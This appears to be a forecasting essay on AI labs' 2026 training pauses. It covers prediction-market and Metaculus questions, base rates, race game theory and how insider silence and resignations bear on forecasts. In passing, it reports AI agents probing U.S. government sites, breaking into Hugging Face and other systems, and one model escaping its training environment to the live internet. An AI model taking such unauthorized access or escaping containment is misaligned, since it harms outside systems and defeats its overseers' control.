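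News reports dated the start of the pause too late. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) placed the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days. Counting back from 1 October puts its start on 20 September, so it was almost half over when the public heard of it.

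OpenAI described the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The company had set its agents to attack the new defenses. They found ways to reach the live internet, and the company then closed those routes. Nobody outside OpenAI had certified that the conditions were met. According to The Straits Times, two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had not verified the fixes for separate holes they had found in OpenAI's internal systems.

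OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). This is the closest case in the table to a halt, because the company set no new date. But the decision ended only one release, since OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

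### Anthropic's two changes of course

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two companies as publicly diverging, but noted that neither was stopping and that both had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

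Anthropic's statement was conditional, so the training pause that Mills and Sabin reported does not prove it false. A second stop followed. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data.)

The company wanted the next generation of models to meet a higher standard than it could yet guarantee, and Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected it to make up for some but by no means all of the lost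 time. He said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

In February, one company dropped its written promise to pause, yet by December it had paused or postponed training twice. OpenAI's written policy was still in force in August, and the company slowed down roughly as the policy required. Two companies are too few to show whether written commitments predict pauses, but these cases suggest that a forecaster should not lower the probability of a pause much when a company withdraws a promise or declares a pause unnecessary.

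### What the forecasters had said

Metaculus is a public forecasting site where members enter probabilities without betting money. In a question opened there in September 2023, jleibowich and will_aldred asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of their models before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". On that question, 52 people made forecasts, and it resolved No for all three companies.

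A second Metaculus question was whether any of the same companies would announce before 2026 that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". In October 2025, the forecast was 0.1%, which is the lowest figure a member can enter and so means little more than "almost certainly not". None of the companies announced such a pause.

In mid-June 2026, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, put the chance of a safety pause at xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind before 2027 at about 10%. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of roughly 10%.

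Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract is worded very broadly. It pays if any of the four companies has "paused development or training on any model", or has paused "any other AI research, for safety reasons". A short pause on a small model would count. The evidence can come from the companies' own releases or from reporting in *The New York Times*.

On those terms, OpenAI's statement of 18 August should have settled the contract as Yes, and its 7 August announcement about Astra was probably enough. Kalshi's rules also move the contract's expiry earlier once a qualifying event occurs. It is unclear how Kalshi settled the contract, and its rules let it review an outcome at its own discretion.

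The 10% now looks low, but a single Yes does not prove it was wrong. With four companies and six and a half months left, the contract covered about 2.2 company-years. A 10% chance over that span is about 5% per company per year, or one pause of any kind at each company every 20 years. That may have been a fair guess in June for a serious pause in training, but it was hard to defend for a contract that any paused research project could trigger. OpenAI's pause in staff use of its long-running model may already have begun by then, although traders could not have known, and it is debatable whether stopping the use of a model counts as pausing research.

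### The same events under different wording

Suppose every question had been open during the second half of 2026. The answers below are readings of the wording, not official resolutions.

| Wording | OpenAI, July pause | Astra slowdown | OpenAI, September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra dropped | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model or research paused for safety reasons (Kalshi) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
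| A model paused because of dangerous capabilities (first Metaculus question) | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| An announced pause of all runs above some size (second Metaculus question) | No | No | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| A halt | No | No | No | No | No |

The July and September pauses may not count under the first Metaculus question because the models' actions triggered them. Breaking into another company demonstrates a dangerous capability, but a strict judge could say that OpenAI paused because of misbehavior and weak security. Only the Astra slowdown clearly fits the question's wording.

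The answer to the second Metaculus question depends on how a judge interprets "size". In September OpenAI stopped training all of its most capable models, which is a limit on capability and not strictly on size. Anthropic postponed its flagship but continued smaller work, which amounts to a size limit if it had no other large run under way.

The Kalshi contract covered one more company, had a later deadline and set a much easier test, so the gap between its 10% and Metaculus's 0.1% does not show that Kalshi's traders were a hundred times more worried than Metaculus's members. The gap might have been even larger if traders had priced the contract's exact terms instead of the general idea of an "AI pause".

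The Kalshi contract also depends on when a pause is reported, because it resolves on what its sources have published by the expiry date, and later revisions don't count. OpenAI disclosed its summer pause 29 days after it shut down its training service. With a similar delay, a pause that began in mid-December would become public in January, and the contract would resolve to No. The chance of a Yes is therefore the chance that a company pauses multiplied by the chance that the company or *The New York Times* reports the pause in time.

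### How much a thin market can tell

In a thin market, where few people trade, the price may reflect one person's opinion or an opinion from weeks ago. Suppose the best offer to buy a contract is 6 cents and the best offer to sell is 14 cents. A website might show the midpoint, 10%, but a trader who thought the probability was anywhere between 6% and 14% would have no reason to trade. If sellers are offering only 500 contracts below 20 cents, someone can push the price to 20 cents for less than $100.

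Such errors last because traders earn little by correcting them. A trader who thinks that a 10-cent contract is worth 30 cents expects to gain 20 cents on each one, or $100 on 500 contracts. She must read the terms, follow the news and wait up to six months for that money. Kalshi also sets a position accountability level of $25,000 per member for each deadline, which gives large investors little reason to study the question. Prices near zero are even less precise because the smallest step is one cent, so the contract cannot distinguish a probability of 1% from the 0.1% on Metaculus.

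A price from a thin market is still a weak signal of what some attentive people think. A forecaster can check how many contracts have traded and how far apart the buying and selling offers are. If few have traded and the gap is wide, a move from 10% to 15% after a rumor is almost no evidence about the rumor.

### What base rate can so short a record support?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no pauses in training for safety reasons between the end of September 2023 and 20 July 2026. Three companies over 2.8 years make 8.4 company-years. When an event has never occurred, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, which is about 3 divided by the time observed.

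3 / 8.4 = 0.36 a year

Even before the summer, the record was compatible with any rate from near zero to one pause per company every three years. The 5% a year implied by the Kalshi price was well within that range, and if the traders made a mistake, it was about the wording.

In the 138 days from 20 July to 5 December, the same three companies had four pauses affecting training, two at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. Averaging the two periods gives about 0.4 pauses per company per year, which is too high for the earlier period and too low for this one. By the second period, the models had become able to break out of their test environments, and the companies had started to look for it.

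If the recent rate continued, the group would average 2.6 pauses in the next 90 days. The chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−2.6) = 93%

This estimate is too confident, because the count starts on the day of the crisis that caused the first pause. Leaving that pause out gives 86%. The four pauses also had related causes, so they are weaker evidence than four independent events, and the rate could fall quickly if the new safeguards work. A range of roughly 60% to 90% seems defensible for a broadly worded question. The figure should be far lower for a pause of all large training runs, since at most two events in the record qualify and both are arguable.

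Many forecasts will be about whether a company will pause in the weeks after it publicly admits that its model did something alarming. Only the summer incidents can be used to test such forecasts, because in September OpenAI revealed the escape and the pause on the same day, which left no time to make a forecast. In the summer incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other systems. OpenAI paused training within weeks, Anthropic argued that it did not need to, and Meta is not known to have paused. That is one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 91%. If the window is a few months instead of a few weeks, Anthropic's later pause may make it two in three.

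The count changes again if each incident is a separate case. By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents took unauthorized actions, according to Kahn, and most of those disclosures led to no new pause. A forecaster might start with about a one in three chance of a pause after an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, and a few percent after a routine disclosure. Both numbers are guesses and should be revised if the next few cases don't fit them.

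Very short stops will make counting harder. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It has also built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Stopping the escaped model's run in September had taken hours. As stops become quicker and easier, a company may make dozens that nobody reports, and answering the broadest forecasting questions will be almost the same as predicting whether the company has a working alarm. A question for 2027 should therefore set a minimum length and scope, such as seven days without reinforcement learning on a company's most capable model.

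The AI record adds almost nothing to an estimate of how often programs halt. The three companies had no halts in about 9.5 company-years, which by the rule of three is consistent with any rate up to about 32% a year. The nuclear rate of 2.5% a year for unfinished programs is based on far more experience and remains the better starting point. The AI cases are more useful for judging how long a pause will last. OpenAI resumed training after both of its completed training pauses, which lasted 14 and 11 days.

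## When does a competitor in a race have reason to stop?

A competitor's reasons to stop depend on whether it is leading or trailing and whether it can see its rivals stopping. Base rates average over these differences. Public facts often show a competitor's position before any insider speaks. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps forecasters judge whether that position is a reason to raise or lower a forecast.

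### A race between two developers

When two developers are in a race, whether each one continues or stops depends on the prize for winning, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both, what it would lose by being the only one to stop, and what it can see of the other.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out and rejects the reasoning of people who favor racing. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it stops alone, though only the order of these numbers matters. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 3. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, if one side stops, the other still has no reason to stop.

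Racing may also carry a chance q of a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides. If we take the example's numbers literally, a developer that races alone then expects 4 × (1 − q), which is less than the 3 it gets when both stop once q passes 25%. Above that point, stopping is the best response to a rival that stops, but it is still a bad response to a rival that races, because it brings 0 for certain. The game now has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve for itself by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides stop, and in the other, both race.

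At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival is not certain to race and may change course, since each side's conduct influences the other's. A forecaster should therefore not treat two rivals' chances of stopping as independent.

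### When one stop brings another

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a race over time. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and they cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have built.

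A firm whose rival has already stopped compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the hazard rate of disaster. If progress would raise profits by 50% a year, the firm carries on alone when the hazard rate is 30% a year, but stops when it is above 50%.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Then neither firm continues past the point where the hazard outweighs the gain. A firm can stop there without risking being left behind, because it knows its rival will see the stop and have no reason to continue. If a firm stops earlier, its rival will continue for a while because the rival still gains by doing so.

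Now suppose the news takes a random time to arrive. The firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime, and the disaster can still happen. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, with time measured in years, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25%. The firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. The hazard is 1 a year, so a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. The outcomes are worth the following, in years of current profit:

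| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Both race forever | 1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never notices | 1 / (0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 |
| One stops and the other notices after two years on average, then stops | 3.24 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever if the rival takes less than 15 years, on average, to notice. The limit is this long because a joint stop is worth so much here that even a 6% chance of the rival noticing before the disaster justifies stopping first. With a longer average delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium alongside a joint stop.

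The last step is doubt about the rival. Each firm now thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two years, the case works out as follows:

- If a firm gives less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above 17%, stopping first beats racing forever. At 50%, the chance that two willing firms still race forever is at most about 4%.

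These thresholds are low because the disaster is so likely. With a hazard of 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm needs to be about 38% confident that its rival will follow before it will stop.

Faster news usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At 8% confidence, both firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile again.

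### Hidden models and laggards

Real pauses are rarely permanent. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a racing firm, and disaster is possible only while the most capable model is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. If it is high and each firm can see the other's progress, racing no matter what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

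When the firms do keep pace with safety, the one behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait. A laggard that keeps working after a leader pauses has therefore not refused to cooperate, and should be judged once it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a compatible result about deployment. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

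Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that outsiders see a model only when the company releases it. A firm can race in secret during that lag and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Their formula gives a longest lag at which two firms can still keep to a safe pace. Suppose profits respond to progress as in the earlier example, safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. (These inputs are invented.)

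| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows a joint slowdown |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | None |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Even when a joint slowdown is possible, joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the lag. Secrecy about a pause is a separate problem, since rivals relying on public news could not respond to OpenAI's summer pause while it lasted.

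### A pause gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that have agreed to freeze their capabilities, with one six months behind the other. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap in capability would not have changed.

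That shrinking window is the time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches it in time. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

As the window shrinks, reaching 32% takes more inspection. By month 18.9, the inspections cost more than cooperation is worth, so the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of inspection would let the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and even the original cost would be too high.

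Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a prediction. The example is more useful to a forecaster for showing that, if chips keep accumulating and nothing else changes, a pause that has lasted 18 months is more fragile than one that has lasted six. Joint safety research that inspectors can verify makes a pause more durable, and in the example it extends the agreement to month 25.5.

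### Knowing how close the rival is

Seeing that a rival has stopped can make stopping safer, but seeing how far it has got may have the opposite effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

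Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, skill matters much more than risk-taking | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, risk-taking matters more | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last column, a leader cuts safety to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind, but can be careful if its lead is wide. Of the three cases, the safest is always the one in which competitors know no one's capability, including their own. But knowing both one's own capability and the rival's can be less risky than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and cutting corners is a good substitute for skill, as in the second row.

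*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the important assumption that the highest score always wins, so the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. Revealing capabilities then does harm if the rivals turn out to be close, but does good if they turn out to be far apart, because they then compete less. The harm outweighs the good only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory very likely. Information about the rival would have removed Einstein's reason to race. He later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

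*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relates luck to the decision to stop. Two states either pause or race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race and shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause.

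| State's position | Rival's choice | Winner fairly predictable | Winner less predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with rival | Pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Level with rival | Races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Behind | Pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Behind | Races | 16.4 | 3.6 |

Uncertainty about who will win favors pausing because it makes cutting corners less rewarding. Against a paused rival at the same level, a racing state wins 82% of the time when the outcome is more predictable and 68% when it is less so. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula only makes the winner harder to predict and still assumes that someone wins. Doubt about whether anyone can win might affect the decision differently.

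### What the models leave out

These models treat a company or country as one decision-maker, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge for states. But companies have employees who can resign, investors who want returns, and regulators who can order a stop. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh cite the statement, but the firms in their model have no employees who could resign. A regulator could also stop every firm at once, so that no firm would have to trust the others to stop. An observer could mistake this for one company following another.

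The assumption that a disaster harms every competitor equally is also weak. A break-in by a company's own agents brings lawsuits and scrutiny mainly to that company. OpenAI's pauses in July and September followed its own incidents, which gave it a reason to stop that its rivals only partly shared. A stop over a newly discovered danger in a shared method should raise the probability that a rival will also stop by more than a stop over one company's bad security would.

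Companies also disagree about the hazard, whereas both firms in *Racing to Ruin* know it. A chief executive who thinks the danger is negligible will behave like the type that never stops, even if he is rational. There are also more than two developers, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a moratorium harder, although Fudenberg and Koh's limit on how far firms race still holds for larger groups with perfect visibility.

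Some predictions can be checked:

- A rival that stops in response should do so after the first stop becomes public, and before news that it has ended.
- Laggards should keep going until they are nearly level.
- In a highly decisive race, companies should cut safety testing more when public results show them neck and neck.
- Long pauses should break down sooner where computing power grows faster.

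So far there is little to test them on. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, nine weeks after OpenAI's September pause became public and five weeks after OpenAI said it had resumed. The timing makes the delay look more like a separate decision than a response to OpenAI's pause.

### The rival's chances after the first stop

Most of these models give a yes or no answer once the inputs are fixed. The forecast is a probability because the forecaster doesn't know the inputs, such as how dangerous the rival thinks the work is.

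| Model | Does the rival stop after the first stop? |
|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, once it notices, if it is willing and the hazard exceeds the gain. At 50% willingness, the chance within a year is 20% if news takes two years on average and 49% if it takes three months, barring disaster. |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | A laggard does not stop until it is level. It then slows to a safe pace if both firms expect that, and otherwise races on. |
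| Gan | No, if the first stop is unilateral. Under a verified agreement, yes, while inspection is worth its cost. |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if it thinks a catastrophe costly enough. In the predictable case, the threshold is 1.6 safe wins for a level rival and 3.6 for one behind. |
| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | No probability, because teams choose how careful to be and not whether to stop. |

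A forecaster can combine the conditions. Suppose one company halts, and the forecaster gives a 30% chance that its rival considers the work dangerous enough to halt too. If the rival then has an 80% chance of learning of the halt and acting within a year, the chance that it follows is 24%. If it doesn't follow, the yearly base rate of 2.5% still applies, which brings the total chance that the rival halts that year to about 26%. If the rival is behind and has only a 50% chance of catching up that year, the total falls to about 14%.

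The forecast should also fall as time passes without a second stop, and it should fall faster when news travels quickly. Suppose the observer first thought it 50% likely that a rival would stop as soon as it learned of the halt. After the rival has continued work for six months, that estimate should drop to 12% if such news takes three months on average to reach it, but only to 44% if it takes two years.

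## Who chooses to speak, and what does silence show?

To learn how dangerous a company's leaders think their work is, outsiders mostly rely on people who choose to tell them. This self-selected evidence can mislead even when everyone who speaks is honest, because the people who stay quiet may know or believe something different.

### From knowing to being heard

For an account to reach the public, a person must know something, want to speak, be able to speak, and be heard. The share of people who pass each step differs between a program that is continuing and one that is quietly stopping. The table gives an example using an invented program with a staff of 200.

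| Step | Program continues | Program is quietly stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is happening | 200 | 20 |
| Want to tell outsiders | 10% of them | 5% of them |
| Are able to, and accept the risk | 20% of those | 20% of those |
| Get a hearing | All | Half |
| Expected public accounts | 4 | 0.1 |

Everyone on a continuing program knows it is continuing, while only a few leaders may know of a planned halt. People who object to the work speak because they hope to change it. Someone content with a quiet halt already has what she wanted, and talking could embarrass her employer or even reopen the decision. Reporters can also write more easily about a researcher who quits over a danger than about an unconfirmed rumor that a project has wound down.

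On these numbers, about 90% of halts would produce no public account. If nobody ever falsely reports a halt, the absence of such accounts has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 (halt versus no halt), so it is almost no evidence that the program hasn't stopped.

The pattern can reverse when most of the staff want the work to continue. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in a recent quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. An employee whose wealth depends on the next model has a reason to leak a plan to cancel it and to keep quiet about its dangers.

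The risk of speaking also affects how many people speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about the risks of AI, as The Hill reported. Six of them withheld their names, and the group complained of broad confidentiality agreements. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Worry had probably grown by then, but the second group also took a much smaller risk, so we can't tell from the numbers how much it had grown.

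### Counting resignations

Suppose that an average of four people a year publicly resign over a program's dangers if it is continuing. If a halt is near, the average is two, because some critics stay to see it happen. Suppose also that the number of resignations follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k resignations is

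P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). Dividing the chance under a halt by the chance under continuation gives

likelihood ratio = e^2 × (2/4)^k = 7.4 / 2^k

| Public resignations in the year | Chance if the program continues | Chance if a halt is near | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 13.5% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 27.1% | 3.7 |
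| 2 | 14.7% | 27.1% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.0% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 1.2% | 0.12 |

Three resignations in a year would make headlines but would lower a 5% forecast of a halt only to 4.6%. A year with no resignations would raise the same 5% forecast to 28%.

That second figure depends on the staff being free to speak. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone is gagged, whether or not a halt is near. A gagged staff always produces silence, so the ratio becomes

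(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.018) = 1.1

and the forecast rises only from 5% to 5.5%. Even a 10% chance of a gag cuts the ratio from 7.4 to 1.9. One odd consequence is that a single resignation is now better evidence of a halt than none at all. It proves that people can speak, which restores the ratio of 3.7 for a year in which only one person did.

Silence can even count against a halt. If companies that are continuing gag their staff 60% of the time and those that are stopping do so 40% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.79 for a halt.

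The averages are also guesses. Resignations may rise before a halt if the leaders are fighting over it, or if engineers who want to keep building go elsewhere. The count is of little use to a forecaster who cannot say in advance which way it should move. People also do not always leave independently. If critics resign in pairs, the averages of four and two people become two pairs and one pair, and the ratio for silence falls from 7.4 to 2.7.

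Deciding which departures to count is also hard. ynet's *רגע לפני הנפקת הענק* lists senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 from operations, product, research, ethics and marketing. One left after nine months to pursue other opportunities, and another thought a run of product launches made it a good time to go. Some outsiders saw the departures as a worrying sign before a share offering, and others thought the company was clearing up its management. Suppose eight departures a year are unrelated to danger and an observer counts them anyway. The averages become 12 and 10, and a count of ten gives a ratio of only 1.2, whereas the matching count of two, without the unrelated departures, would have given 1.8.

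### When a company keeps quiet

Silence from the company itself needs separate treatment, because the company can nearly always speak if it wants to. Economists have studied when people reveal information they hold. Two classic papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), describe a seller who knows the quality of a product and can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what the seller tells them.

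Suppose an AI company has a safety result between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and wants outsiders to think the result is high. If outsiders assume that a silent company has an average result, 50, every company above 50 does better by publishing. The silent ones then average 25, so every company above 25 publishes. The average among silent companies keeps halving until only a company with a result of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling, and it implies that outsiders should assume a silent company has the worst possible result.

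A company that wanted credit for halting a dangerous project would announce the halt and let outsiders check it. If a company hasn't done this, its project is probably still running.

The argument fails if the company might have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that companies with bad news can then hide among those with no news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company never ran the test. Outsiders can no longer treat silence as a 0, and any company with a result below about 41 stays silent. Of the silent companies, 71% have no result and 29% have a poor one. If outsiders are 90% sure that the company ran the test, the cutoff falls to 24. A rule that requires companies to run a test therefore makes their silence more informative, even if it doesn't require them to publish the result.

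Disclosure can also hurt the discloser, for example by helping competitors. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Verrecchia studied a seller who loses a fixed amount by revealing anything. If that loss is 20 points in the example, companies below 40 stay silent and outsiders should value silence at 20.

Both exceptions apply to halts. Outsiders often don't know that a company or state has made a decision it could disclose. A company that has stopped may not want its investors or customers to know, and a state may want its enemies to believe that it still has the weapon. Suppose a company that had halted would announce it within a month 70% of the time, and a company that was continuing would falsely announce a halt 2% of the time. A month of silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.98, or 0.31, which lowers a 10% probability of a halt to 3.3%. If the halted company would announce it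 only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.82 and the probability falls only to 8.3%. OpenAI was slow to disclose its pauses in 2026, so a week or two of silence from that company should hardly change a forecast.

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models firms that choose when to disclose information, and finds that bad news about the market can prompt them to release what they were withholding. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models after OpenAI had disclosed its incident, which fits this pattern. But Anthropic and Meta may have started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, in which case they had not been withholding anything.

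### Do people allow for what they don't hear?

Unraveling requires an audience that is suspicious of silence, and experiments suggest that many people are not suspicious enough. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. That player earned more if a second player guessed high, while the second player earned more for guessing accurately. Players reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. Many guessers still guessed too high when no number was reported, unless they had repeated feedback. Forecasters of halts rarely get such feedback, because the truth about a silent company may take years to come out.

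A market test gave a similar result. Film distributors sometimes withhold a film from critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) compared 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film raised its American box office by 10% to 30% over similar films that critics had seen. Some of the audience evidently did not treat the missing reviews as a warning.

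People also neglect selection when they can see some of the evidence. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw only some of the numbers, and which ones they saw depended on whether each number was on the same side of 100 as their first guess. Suppose a participant sees 110, 130 and 150 and knows that the three hidden numbers are all below 100. The hidden numbers should average about 70, so the best estimate is 100. Many participants instead averaged only the numbers they could see, which here gives 130. Further tests suggested that participants often hadn't thought about the hidden numbers at all.

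Knowing that the evidence is one-sided may not be enough to correct for it either. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave some participants only one side's arguments in a legal dispute. These participants favored that side, and were more confident but less accurate than those who heard both. An observer who has read three resignation letters is in much the same position. Contacting ten randomly chosen former employees would help, because the sample could then include those who are content.

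### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the largest body of public testimony from AI insiders. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that work.

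The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", the problem that the race models describe. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". He thought they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it.

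*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a still later count of 1,386. So not everyone missing from the first day's list had refused to sign.

To judge the number of signatures, a forecaster needs to know how many people could have signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's calculation, which divided the number of signatories on the first evening by the number of staff on LinkedIn. LinkedIn lists far more OpenAI staff than press reports do. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026), so steady growth would put it at about 6,000 in late July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee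 Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its headcount for 30 September from the company's share filing.

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Staff by other figures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | About 5,300 | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | About 6,000 | 5.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No other figure | |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | About 21,500 | 5.1% |

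The 1.9% for DeepMind is probably too high, because most of the 199 are listed only as Google employees, and at least one works in Google's cloud business. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople, who may know little about training plans. But the chief scientists of several companies signed, so the share among senior researchers was probably well above 5%.

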